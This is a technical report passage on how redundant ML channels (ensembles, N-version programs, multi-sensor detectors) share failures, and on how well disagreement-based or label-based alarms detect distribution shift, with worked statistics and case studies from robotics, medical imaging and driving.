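Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of their programs that would fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ(x) the difficulty of x. For neural networks, the population is all the networks that one training recipe could produce, for example from different seeds, and θ(x) is the share that get x wrong.

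Developing two channels independently means drawing two members of this population at random. On any one input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives three rates:

- **error rate of each channel:** e = mean of θ
- **joint failure rate:** J = mean of θ² = e² + variance of θ
- **disagreement rate with two classes:** D = mean of 2θ(1 − θ)

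If the channels failed independently across all inputs, J would be e². J is instead e² plus the variance of θ, so the channels fail together more often than chance unless every input is equally hard. When one channel fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. Dividing the variance by e(1 − e) gives the error correlation, κ.

In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on only about 0.003%. The programmers in this example never communicate, so keeping teams apart, or giving networks different seeds, isn't enough to make failures independent.

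Two channels are most likely to disagree on an input at θ = 0.5, where they differ half of the time. The probability of disagreement falls towards both ends of the scale, and is 9.5% at both θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.95. Comparing two channels' outputs therefore can't distinguish an input that nearly every channel gets right from one that nearly every channel gets wrong.

### Working a shift through the model

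Suppose there are two classes and two kinds of input, easy ones with θ = 0.01 and hard ones. The table compares two shifts that each make half of the inputs hard. In the middle column, the hard inputs are the same kind as before the shift. In the last column, they are a new kind that almost every channel gets wrong.

| | Before the shift | More of the same hard inputs | Hard inputs of a new kind |
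|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard inputs | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| θ on hard inputs | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Error rate of each channel | 5% | 21% | 48% |
| Disagreement | 6.6% | 25.2% | 5.7% |
| Both wrong | 1.7% | 8.4% | 45.1% |
| Error correlation (κ) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

In the middle column, error and disagreement both roughly quadruple, so a monitor that tracks disagreement would detect the shift. Abe and colleagues found something similar on natural shifts, where the new images behaved much like ordinary hard ones. In the last column, error is almost ten times as high as before, yet the channels disagree slightly less often. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 94% of the time.

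*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a program's operating environment as a probability distribution over its inputs. A covariate shift changes this distribution but not θ(x). The inputs with θ = 0.95 were therefore always possible but almost never occurred before the shift, so ordinary test data would have contained few or none of them.

Concept shift changes θ itself. If the correct answer to a two-class input flips, every channel that was right is now wrong, and θ becomes 1 − θ. An easy input with θ = 0.01 then has θ = 0.99, but disagreement stays at 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%.

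The last column also shows an extreme failure of calibration. Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error when an ensemble is calibrated. In a calibrated ensemble, an answer that 95% of the networks choose is wrong 5% of the time, but on the new hard inputs such an answer is always wrong.

Adding channels doesn't help with such inputs. Eckhardt and Lee show that a majority vote reduces failures on inputs with θ below 0.5 and increases them on those with θ above 0.5. With three channels, the vote would lower the error rate from 21% to 18% in the middle column but raise it from 48% to almost 50% in the last. As the number of channels grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of inputs that most channels get wrong.

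With more than two classes, networks can still disagree on an input with a high θ. If 95% of networks fail on an input but spread their answers evenly over nine wrong classes, two of them will still disagree about 90% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee treat joint failures as equally bad whether or not the wrong answers match, because they assume nobody could take over when a vote fails. But an alarm based on disagreement misses a joint failure only when the networks give the same wrong answer.

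### Channels built by different methods

A designer who deliberately builds two channels in different ways draws them from two populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case. Each method, A and B, has its own difficulty for every input, and the joint failure rate becomes

**J = mean of θ_A θ_B = e_A e_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B**

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the channels fail together *less* often than independent ones would.

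For example, suppose half of the inputs have θ = 0.41 for method A and 0.01 for method B, and the other half have the reverse. Each channel is wrong on 21% of inputs, as in the middle column of the table. Both are wrong on 0.4%, compared with 8.4% for two channels from the same method and 4.4% for independent ones. They disagree on 41% of inputs, and almost every failure produces a disagreement. This is the best case for engineered diversity. A camera that works poorly in the dark and a heat sensor that works poorly on hot days might come close to it.

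However, the covariance depends not only on the methods but also on which inputs occur. Suppose a shift replaces half of the inputs with a new kind that has θ = 0.95 under both methods. Each channel's error rate rises to 58%, and disagreement falls from 41% to 25%. Both channels are now wrong on 45% of inputs, well above the 34% that independent failures would give. The pair's error correlation has gone from negative to strongly positive. A negative correlation measured on ID data is therefore little evidence of how the channels will fail on inputs that the test data lacked.

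Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely estimate θ, because they would need many independently developed programs. Designers of neural networks can estimate it more easily, by training 50 networks with one method and counting how many get each labelled input wrong. This would identify hard inputs in the data they have, but not those that appear after a future shift.

### Why every channel may give the same wrong answer

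A shared shortcut is the clearest cause. For example, networks trained on CelebA tend to label blond men "not blond". This raises θ for these men, and because there are only two classes, all channels that fail on the same man give the same wrong answer. Such shortcuts may explain why agreement was a poor guide on several subpopulation shifts in ODP-Bench. Changing the seed or architecture does little to remove the shortcut, because all the networks learn it from the same data.

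Labels can have the same effect. They define a network's task, as a specification defines a programmer's. If the annotators of a medical dataset consistently mislabel one kind of scan, all the networks trained on it learn the mistake. A test set labeled by the same annotators would contain the same mistake, so the error would appear only when the channels are tested against labels from another source.

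Even when the labels are correct, models trained on the same data tend to make correlated errors, though the strength of the correlation depends on the models. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Errors were highly correlated between two methods based on decision trees and between two small convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models. They found more widespread correlations among large language models fine-tuned on the same financial news, which they attribute to the models' similar architectures.

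Giving each channel different information helps only if the difference matters to the prediction. Li and colleagues also trained eight models to predict house prices, leaving a different input variable out of each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. These experiments used in-distribution data, so they show how correlated the errors are before a shift but not how a shift changes that.

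A shared encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, limits all the channels that use it, just as a frozen foundation model limits its heads. If the features don't distinguish two kinds of object, channels trained on the same examples will probably confuse the two in the same way.

Some changes don't show in the inputs, or show only in a detail that the channels never learned to use. For example, ice can look like a wet road in a camera image. Channels that all judge braking distance from that image will give the answer for a wet road, and they may agree closely on a distance that is much too short.

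### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested a change of this last kind on a simulated robot. The robot uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and plans by comparing the predictions. Its task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block to a target position with a small round pusher.

In the world model, DINO-WM, a frozen encoder turns each camera frame into features, and a predictor estimates the next frame's features from the last three frames and the robot's actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on the same encoder, each with different starting parameters and a different sample of the training data. Disagreement is the spread of their predictions.

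Earlier tests had mostly compared disagreement with errors in the features, but a robot needs the block's position. Khan and Šiljak trained a separate network, a probe, to read that position from the features. The physical error is the distance between the position read from a prediction and the true position.

They ran 200 pairs of simulations with the same starting state and actions, and changed something partway through one simulation of each pair. The predictors looked one step ahead from real frames, so they could respond to the change. The table shows how error and disagreement changed relative to the unchanged simulation.

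| What changed | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Lighting only | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

The slippery floor nearly tripled the error, while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. The lighting change raised disagreement more than any other change, even though it did not affect the physics. The 4% rise in error with the lighting change comes from the probe misreading the relit images.

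The result for the shove is less surprising, because no predictor could have forecast it. But two steps later, the predictors' input showed the displaced block, and disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its normal level.

Differences in how far the block moves don't explain why disagreement fell on the slippery floor. Disagreement usually rises when the block moves further, and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak sorted the steps into five groups by distance moved and compared the two floors within each group. In all five, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor, at between 0.55 and 0.86 times its normal level.

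Disagreement was more useful under ordinary conditions. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, so it tended to be higher where the ensemble's predictions were worse. But a planner feeds each prediction into the next for many steps, and by the fifteenth step the correlation had dropped to 0.22. A planner that starts from one frame also can't respond to a change that happens after that frame, because its input doesn't include the change.

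### Why disagreement did not rise

Either the encoder removed the evidence of the slippery floor, or the predictors didn't use it. To find out which, Khan and Šiljak first trained a simple classifier to recognise the changed simulations from the same features that the predictors receive. It detected the slippery floor with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and the lighting change perfectly. The features contained at least some evidence of the slippery floor. They contained much less about the change in friction, with an AUC of 0.60, so the shared encoder was partly responsible for that failure.

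A slippery floor shows in how the block moves between frames, so they then removed all visible motion from the predictors' inputs by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this raised the three predictors' errors by less than 3%. The error of the original DINO-WM predictor, released by its developers, fell by 2.5%. Disagreement rose by about 5%.

For comparison, replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different simulation raised the error by 6–65% and disagreement by 24–28%. The predictors evidently use what the earlier frames show but hardly use the block's movement between them.

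In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, and friction never varied. The current frame and the next action were almost enough to predict what would happen, so a predictor gained little by learning to use the block's motion.

This explains why disagreement didn't rise, but not why it *fell*. It may have fallen because a sliding block has often lost contact with the pusher, though Khan and Šiljak did not test this explanation. In training, untouched blocks stayed still, so all three predictors may have predicted, with little disagreement, that the sliding block would too. In the difficulty model, this would correspond to θ near 1, with every channel giving the same wrong answer.

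### Would a more diverse ensemble have helped?

Khan and Šiljak argue that different starting parameters change how the predictors extrapolate from the information they use, but can't make them respond to information that none of them uses.

The argument is convincing for channels that differ in seed or data sample, but it is still a prediction for more radical kinds of diversity, because all three predictors had the same encoder, architecture and kind of training data. Khan and Šiljak list different encoders as a test still to be done. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, two methods that both ignore motion will both have a high probability of failure, θ, on the slippery floor, however much they differ otherwise. A method that uses motion would have a different θ there, so a channel built with it could disagree with the rest.

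This is close to their proposed remedy, a predictor that estimates friction from recent movement. Some legged robots already do this with about half a second of history. Training on many levels of friction would probably solve this problem too, but the next change might affect something else that never varied in training. Redundant channels should therefore *use* different evidence, not merely process the same evidence differently.

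The study is limited to one task, one world model and a simulator without randomness. The ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the original predictor, and their prediction errors on held-out data were more than twice as large as the original's. Better training would change the amount of disagreement but would have less effect on the ratios in the table, which compare each simulation with its own unchanged twin. The original predictor also failed to use motion, despite its longer training.

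The probe is another weakness, because its typical error was 4.8 pixels, against a measured block error of 7.9 pixels. But when Khan and Šiljak corrected for this error, the rise in block error on the slippery floor grew from 2.79-fold to 3.04-fold, so the probe doesn't seem to have caused the rise.

Another signal, the difference between a predictor's forecast and the actual frame, did respond. It doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold at the shove. Computing it requires only one channel, but it is available only after the robot has acted.

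### Two other studies of robot models

In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the world changed in a way the predictors did not detect. Disagreement can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, where it should work best. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied five predictors that shared one frozen encoder, using a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and were close to the training data, but only 0.03 when the actions were random.

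When the rank correlation is low, disagreement doesn't identify the worst predictions, but average disagreement could still rise and reveal the shift as a whole. Vakalis found higher correlations, 0.78 and 0.42, for two other types of world model. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the first type but slightly worsened it for the other two, so a correction that works for one kind of channel may not work for another.

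Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different way for disagreement to disappear. They studied recurrent world models, which carry a running summary of the past from step to step, on four simulated tasks. They had each model predict 50 steps ahead without new observations, then simulated the same actions to see where the robot's body would have gone. They measured disagreement at each step among five additional predictors.

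The errors in body position accumulated, but disagreement did not grow with them. It stayed low throughout when the starting point was familiar, and even when it started high from an unfamiliar one, it quickly dropped to the same low level. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions drift towards situations common in training, which the predictors agree about but the robot isn't in. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulated robot received, perhaps because the common situations were often successful ones.

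The drop in disagreement from unfamiliar starting points is weaker evidence than it looks, because Berger and colleagues chose those points for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The familiar starting points, which were chosen for low disagreement, don't have this problem, since disagreement stayed low while the errors grew. The evidence for the drift itself comes mainly from plots of the predicted paths, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not definitive findings.

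The drift does not seem to be universal either. Khan and Šiljak looked for it over 50 steps in their own world model, but disagreement kept rising. Berger and colleagues examined a model that works directly with a robot's joint positions and speeds instead of camera images. In unfamiliar situations, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high. Whether a long prediction goes wrong without high disagreement therefore depends on the type of model.

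### What redundancy still buys when failures are correlated

Combining channels can improve reliability even when they share many failures. In the best-known early experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of the same missile-launch program, then ran the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups of three did worse than some single versions.

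*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the initial tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Many of the failures had the same cause. One part of the task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents, so seemingly substantial differences between the programs did not prevent it.

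Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 for a majority vote within a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times.

The averages overstate how well voting worked against shared errors. The worst program alone accounts for 218 of the 387 failures, and voting removes nearly all of those because the other two programs outvote it. The remaining results are close to what the difficulty model predicts if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs (θ = 0.375). Those shared failures would add about 157 to the average for single programs, and voting would reduce that only to 131. If more than half of the programs had made the same mistake, voting would have increased failures.

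Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake, so differences in observed failures can overstate how different two channels are.

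Neither study tested a shift. Ron and colleagues drew all their inputs at random from the same range, and the 419 hard inputs were about 0.04% of the total. Suppose a new environment raised that share to 10%, and 18 of the 48 programs still failed on the hard inputs. A typical program would be wrong on about 3.8% of all inputs and a vote of three on about 3.1%. Voting would then remove only about a sixth of the failures, compared with two thirds in the original test, even though the programs would be the same.

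## How reliable is an alarm that fires when channels disagree?

Channels that share many failures can still disagree more often when conditions change, and a monitor can use this as a warning in two ways. It can flag a single input on which the channels disagree, which helps decide whether to act on the answer to that input. It can also raise an alarm when the disagreement rate over many inputs is unusually high, which helps decide whether to keep using the system under the new conditions.

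### An alarm on a single input

Setting up this alarm takes four steps.

1. Choose a score. For class labels, it can simply be whether the answers differ. For numbers such as steering angles, it is the distance between them. Some robot controllers produce a slightly different action each time they run, so one method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) draws several actions from each network and averages the distances between them.
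2. Compute the score on ID inputs that the networks did not train on.
3. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these inputs, say 1%, exceeds it. This share is the false-alarm rate.
4. In use, flag every input whose score exceeds the threshold.

The alarm fires without delay, but it has no adjustable threshold when the two channels output only class labels. The hypothetical tissue classifiers introduced at the start of this report disagree on 8% of patches from the old hospitals and 24% from the new one. An alarm that fires on every disagreement would therefore flag 24% of the new patches, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. Its AUC would be (1 + 0.24 − 0.08)/2 = 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

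Requiring several threshold crossings in a row before raising an alarm filters out brief glitches. *LM-X* (2026), a robot controller, raises an alarm when its own predicted uncertainty rises faster than a threshold three times in a row. The threshold gives a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, and alarms came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure. The same rule would work for disagreement.

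### An alarm on the disagreement rate

To monitor the disagreement rate, a designer measures its in-distribution (ID) value, p₀, and chooses a window of n inputs. The threshold is the rate that only 1% of ID windows exceed, which is about p₀ + 2.33 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The window must be long enough for a real rise to stand out from chance. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ with 1% false alarms and 90% probability, it needs

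**n = [(2.33 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²**

For a rise from 8% to 12%, this gives [(0.631 + 0.416)/0.04]², or about 690 independent inputs. A window of that size would contain an average of 55 disagreements before the shift and 83 after it, and the monitor would raise an alarm at about 72.

The table applies the formula to other examples, all starting from 8% disagreement.

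| Disagreement after the shift | Example | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | The tissue classifiers at the new hospital | 55 |
| 16% | A pair on the CIFAR-10.1 agreement line | 190 |
| 12% | | 690 |
| 10% | Fine-tuned copies of one model whose error triples | 2,600 |

Disagreement between the tissue classifiers can barely tell a single shifted patch from an unshifted one, but 55 patches are enough to detect the shift. Shift also does great harm to the fine-tuned copies' performance, but detecting it takes almost 50 times as many inputs.

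A longer window detects smaller changes but responds more slowly. If the monitor continuously checks the latest 690 inputs, the expected count reaches the threshold once about 415 of them come from the new conditions. The calculation treats the 8% as exact. If a designer had to estimate it from a sample as large as the window, the sample and the window would each need roughly twice as many inputs.

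### Video frames and repeated tests

A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers 690 frames in 23 seconds, but they are far from independent. If two channels disagree about a pedestrian in one frame, they will probably disagree in the next, because the scene has barely changed. Suppose the correlation between disagreements in neighbouring frames is r, and it shrinks by a factor of r with each additional frame between them. Then n frames carry about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent inputs. With r = 0.95, 39 frames are worth one independent input, so collecting the equivalent of 690 independent inputs takes about 15 minutes instead of 23 seconds.

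Even 15 minutes of in-distribution data may cover only one road and one rain shower. If the data don't include enough ordinary variety, the monitor will flag every tunnel as a distribution shift.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 separate windows is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each window needs 690 independent inputs and one arrives each second, 100 windows last 19 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would produce about 52 false alarms an hour. Lowering the rate to 0.01% per window would keep the probability for 100 windows below 1%, but each window would then need about 1,270 inputs, and the probability would still grow with every further window.

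Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this growth with a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds on an average that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor can therefore check after every input while keeping the chance of a false alarm within the chosen limit. The bounds are wider than those of a single test, so alarms come later.

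### Disagreement against plain confidence

Comparing only the channels' top answers discards information. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) instead compares all the probabilities that two networks assign. One of its measures is the Hellinger distance, which takes the square roots of the probabilities, adds up the squared differences between the networks, halves the sum and takes its square root. It is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1. The distance is 0.26 between outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), which favor the same class, but only 0.14 between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which favor different classes.

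They compared 19 networks in pairs and measured how well each score separated ordinary images from artificially damaged ones. Confidence here is the highest probability a network gives to any class. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The table shows AUC at the mildest and most severe levels of damage.

| Images and damage | Confidence | Different top answers | Hellinger distance | KL divergence |
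|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C, mildest | 0.603 | 0.582 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CIFAR-10C, most severe | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100C, mildest | 0.607 | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100C, most severe | 0.775 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.801 |

Disagreement between the networks' top answers was a less reliable alarm than plain confidence at all five levels of image corruption on both CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C. Comparing their full predictions did better than confidence, but by less than a point on CIFAR-10C and at most 2.6 points on CIFAR-100C. That is a small gain for running a second network, unless the system already has one.

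Xia and Bouganis found a clearer disadvantage for disagreement when the new images came from classes absent from training. They measured each network's uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. The next table shows AUC for five networks trained with different seeds.

| New images | One network's entropy | Members' average entropy | Disagreement between members |
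|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Caltech-45 | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| Openimage-O | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.835 |
| iNaturalist | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.820 |
| Average of nine collections | 0.860 | 0.881 | 0.835 |

The ensemble was a better detector than one network, but not because its members disagreed. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member misjudges different images, so averaging the members' scores cancels some of the mistakes. Averaging a better score, called energy, raised the average AUC to 0.902. Averaging made better use of the members' diversity than comparing them did, except, again, on images where a network was confidently wrong.

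Results for robot controllers are similar. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a signal a single controller produces without extra computation detects failures at least as well as methods that draw repeated samples or train a separate detector.

Disagreement remains useful, though, when the channels report no confidence.

### Passing disputes to a human

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that pairs a "black box" network, whose inner workings are hidden, with a second network that does the same task. A person decides whenever the two disagree.

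On ImageNet, the main network was wrong on 25.2% of images and the second on 29.0%. They disagreed on 23.3%. If a person who is always right labels the images they disagree on, the error falls to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the person labels the same number of randomly chosen images.

Two networks trained on the same data often failed on the same images, although Fridman and colleagues were surprised by how differently they failed. Both gave the same wrong answer on 10.7% of images. Subtracting this and the 23.3% on which they disagreed from the sum of their error rates, 54.2%, shows that both were wrong on 20.2% of images, compared with 7.3% if their errors were independent. Their error correlation is 0.65. Disagreement between even such similar networks catches more than half of the main network's errors, but a person has to check almost a quarter of all images.

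They also compared the steering of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with that of a network trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving. Their monitor adds up the difference between the two steering angles over one second, or 30 frames. The best threshold corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees. At that threshold, the monitor predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether either the driver or the car would end automated steering within the next five seconds.

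This accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of seconds from around such handovers and from other driving. In the full data, 6,500 handovers in 420 hours, each counted as a six-second period, make up about 2.6% of the time. If both error rates were 9.6%, the monitor would correctly flag about 84 seconds and falsely flag about 337 in an average hour of driving. A handover is also an imperfect sign of trouble, because a driver might just want to leave the motorway. The second network learned from the same fleet's driving, so the test does not measure how the monitor would perform on unfamiliar roads.

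### A second opinion on brain scans

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used five networks with different architectures to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. The table shows the results for 2,919 CT studies.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
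| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

An alarm that fires on any disagreement would catch 77% of the detector's errors but would also flag 36% of its correct answers. The 138 errors it would miss make up 23% of all the errors, though they are a small percentage of all cases, as Fang and colleagues note. Most of these missed errors involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding, so they were probably hard for almost any network.

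A stricter rule reduces the false alarms, but its usefulness depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues flagged a positive result when at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and a negative result only when none did. If 5% of patients have a bleed, correcting the flagged positive results would raise accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. For negative results, accuracy would rise by only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. The gain is small because the detector's negative results are nearly always right when bleeding is rare.

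These figures come from one varied collection of scans. A shift could change both the error rate and the share of patients with a bleed, so a threshold that worked well before might produce mostly false alarms.

### Alarms that come too late on the road

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five object detectors on a car's approach to a stop sign in a driving simulator. They measured disagreement as the spread of the five confidence scores. At 30 miles per hour on a dry road, the car needs 25.55 metres to stop.

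When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the average confidence at 25.55 metres was effectively zero. Scores can't be negative, so all five detectors must have scored near zero, agreeing that there was no sign. Their scores differed widely only when the car was closer, and the average did not pass the required 0.75 until the car was less than 13.55 metres away. A disagreement alarm would have fired too late for the car to stop comfortably.

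Changing the colour and texture of the sign had a similar effect in clear weather. At a distance of about 32 metres, average confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.15 while the spread narrowed. Vassilev and colleagues selected these cases from about 2,000 simulations to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often this happens. All five detectors also learned from the same photographs.

Different sensors should do better, and we can check this using results from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and recorded whether each one found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

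| Distance | Found by one detector only | Missed by both | Error correlation (κ) | Disputed share of objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 | 25% |
| 10–30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% | 0.28 | 42% |
| 30–50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.33 | 53% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% | 0.48 | 54% |

Disagreement first rises with distance, then falls because distant objects are hard for both sensors. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model predicts this pattern. An alarm on single objects would miss more than half of the objects beyond 50 metres.

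An alarm based on the rate of disputes works better. A car cannot count objects that both detectors miss, so the rate would be the share of detected objects that only one detector found. That share more than doubles with distance and does not fall afterwards, but it hardly changes beyond 30 metres, even though joint misses keep increasing. Distance is not a distribution shift, but fog could make nearby objects similarly hard for both sensors to detect.

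Some faults affect the data before it reaches the channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among them. Two channels that read the same frozen camera frame may agree even though the scene has changed, in which case the alarm does not fire.

### Harmless shifts and silent failures

A disagreement alarm can be wrong because disagreement rises while the system still works, or stays low when it doesn't. Both happened with Khan and Šiljak's simulated robot. A change of lighting raised disagreement without affecting the physics, while a slippery floor nearly tripled the error but lowered disagreement. A monitor could also treat unusually low disagreement as a warning, but it would then have to split its allowance of false alarms between two thresholds.

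A score that detects shifts well may measure harm poorly. In the 2023 experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, KL divergence was among the best detectors of damaged images but gave the worst estimates of how much accuracy had fallen. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar situations that a robot handles well from those in which it fails. Scores based on the robot's observations separated failures from successes more clearly than scores based on its actions. Disagreement between channels' answers, like the action-based scores, is computed from outputs.

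One observation-based alternative is distance in feature space, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. An alarm based on this distance can fire even when every channel gives the same wrong answer. But it may also fire on harmless changes, and it cannot detect changes that don't affect the features.

Comparing the forecast with the outcome did reveal the slippery floor, but only after the robot had acted. For many classifiers, the outcome is never available, and the biopsy result needed to check a tumour detector may take months to arrive.

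### Bounding the error without labels

A monitor could also ignore harmless shifts by raising an alarm only when the error itself must have risen. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, do this without labels for networks that adapt during use. They flag inputs on which the network is unsure. Every error is either flagged or not, so

**error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged**

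Labels are needed to measure the share of inputs that are flagged but predicted correctly and the share that are predicted incorrectly but not flagged. Assume that, under shift, the first share exceeds its in-distribution (ID) level by no more than the second share. The error rate under shift is then at least the share of inputs flagged under shift minus the share flagged but predicted correctly on ID data.

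The alarm did not fire on ordinary ImageNet images, or on satellite images where error rose by no more than the five points allowed. On ImageNet images with severe noise, it fired in fewer than 25 steps. But the method's assumption failed for a network that did not adapt, and checking that assumption requires labels. The method also assumes that inputs are independent, so video frames violate it.

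Disagreement could replace confidence as the flag. The two tissue classifiers disagreed on 8% of the old patches, and the main classifier was right on half of those, or 4% of all old patches. Subtracting that 4% from the 24% disagreement at the new hospital would give a lower bound of 20% on the main classifier's error rate there, which is exactly the true rate. The bound assumes that the 4% share does not rise at the new hospital. More diverse channels can break this assumption. If the two classifiers' errors had become independent there, they would have disagreed on 32% of patches, and the bound would have been 28%, which is above the true error rate.

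### Correcting disagreement with a few labels

Zhang and colleagues use a small number of labels to remove the need for such an assumption. A second network labels the new inputs, and its disagreement with the deployed network serves as a first estimate of the error. In its basic form, the correction is

**estimated error = disagreement on unlabelled inputs + (error on labelled inputs − disagreement on labelled inputs)**

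Suppose a hospital changes its definition of a disease. The scans look the same, so the networks still disagree on 8% of them, but the deployed network is now wrong on 30% of the labelled scans. The estimate is 8 + (30 − 8) = 30%.

The correction works on average even when the second network is bad, but a better network gives more precise estimates and earlier alarms. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels raised one at step 800. The label-free monitor that Schirmer and colleagues proposed in 2025 raised no alarm, though the monitored network did not adapt.

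The unlabelled images shortened the detection delay from 200 steps to 160. Detection at that speed is useful for a hospital that reviews a few scans a day but far too slow for a car approaching a stop sign. The monitor would take longer to detect a sudden shift after a long period of good performance, because it tracks the average error since it started.

The table compares the signals in three situations.

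| Signal | Unfamiliar inputs on which all channels give the same wrong answer | Correct answers change but inputs do not | Harmless change in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Silent | Silent | May raise a false alarm |
| Confidence | Responds only if the networks are unsure | Silent | May raise a false alarm |
| Distance in feature space | Responds if the features record the change | Silent | Likely to raise a false alarm |
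| Forecast compared with outcome | Responds after the outcome | Responds if the outcome reveals the correct answer | May raise a false alarm |
| A few labels | Responds slowly | Responds slowly | Silent, apart from a limited rate of false alarms |

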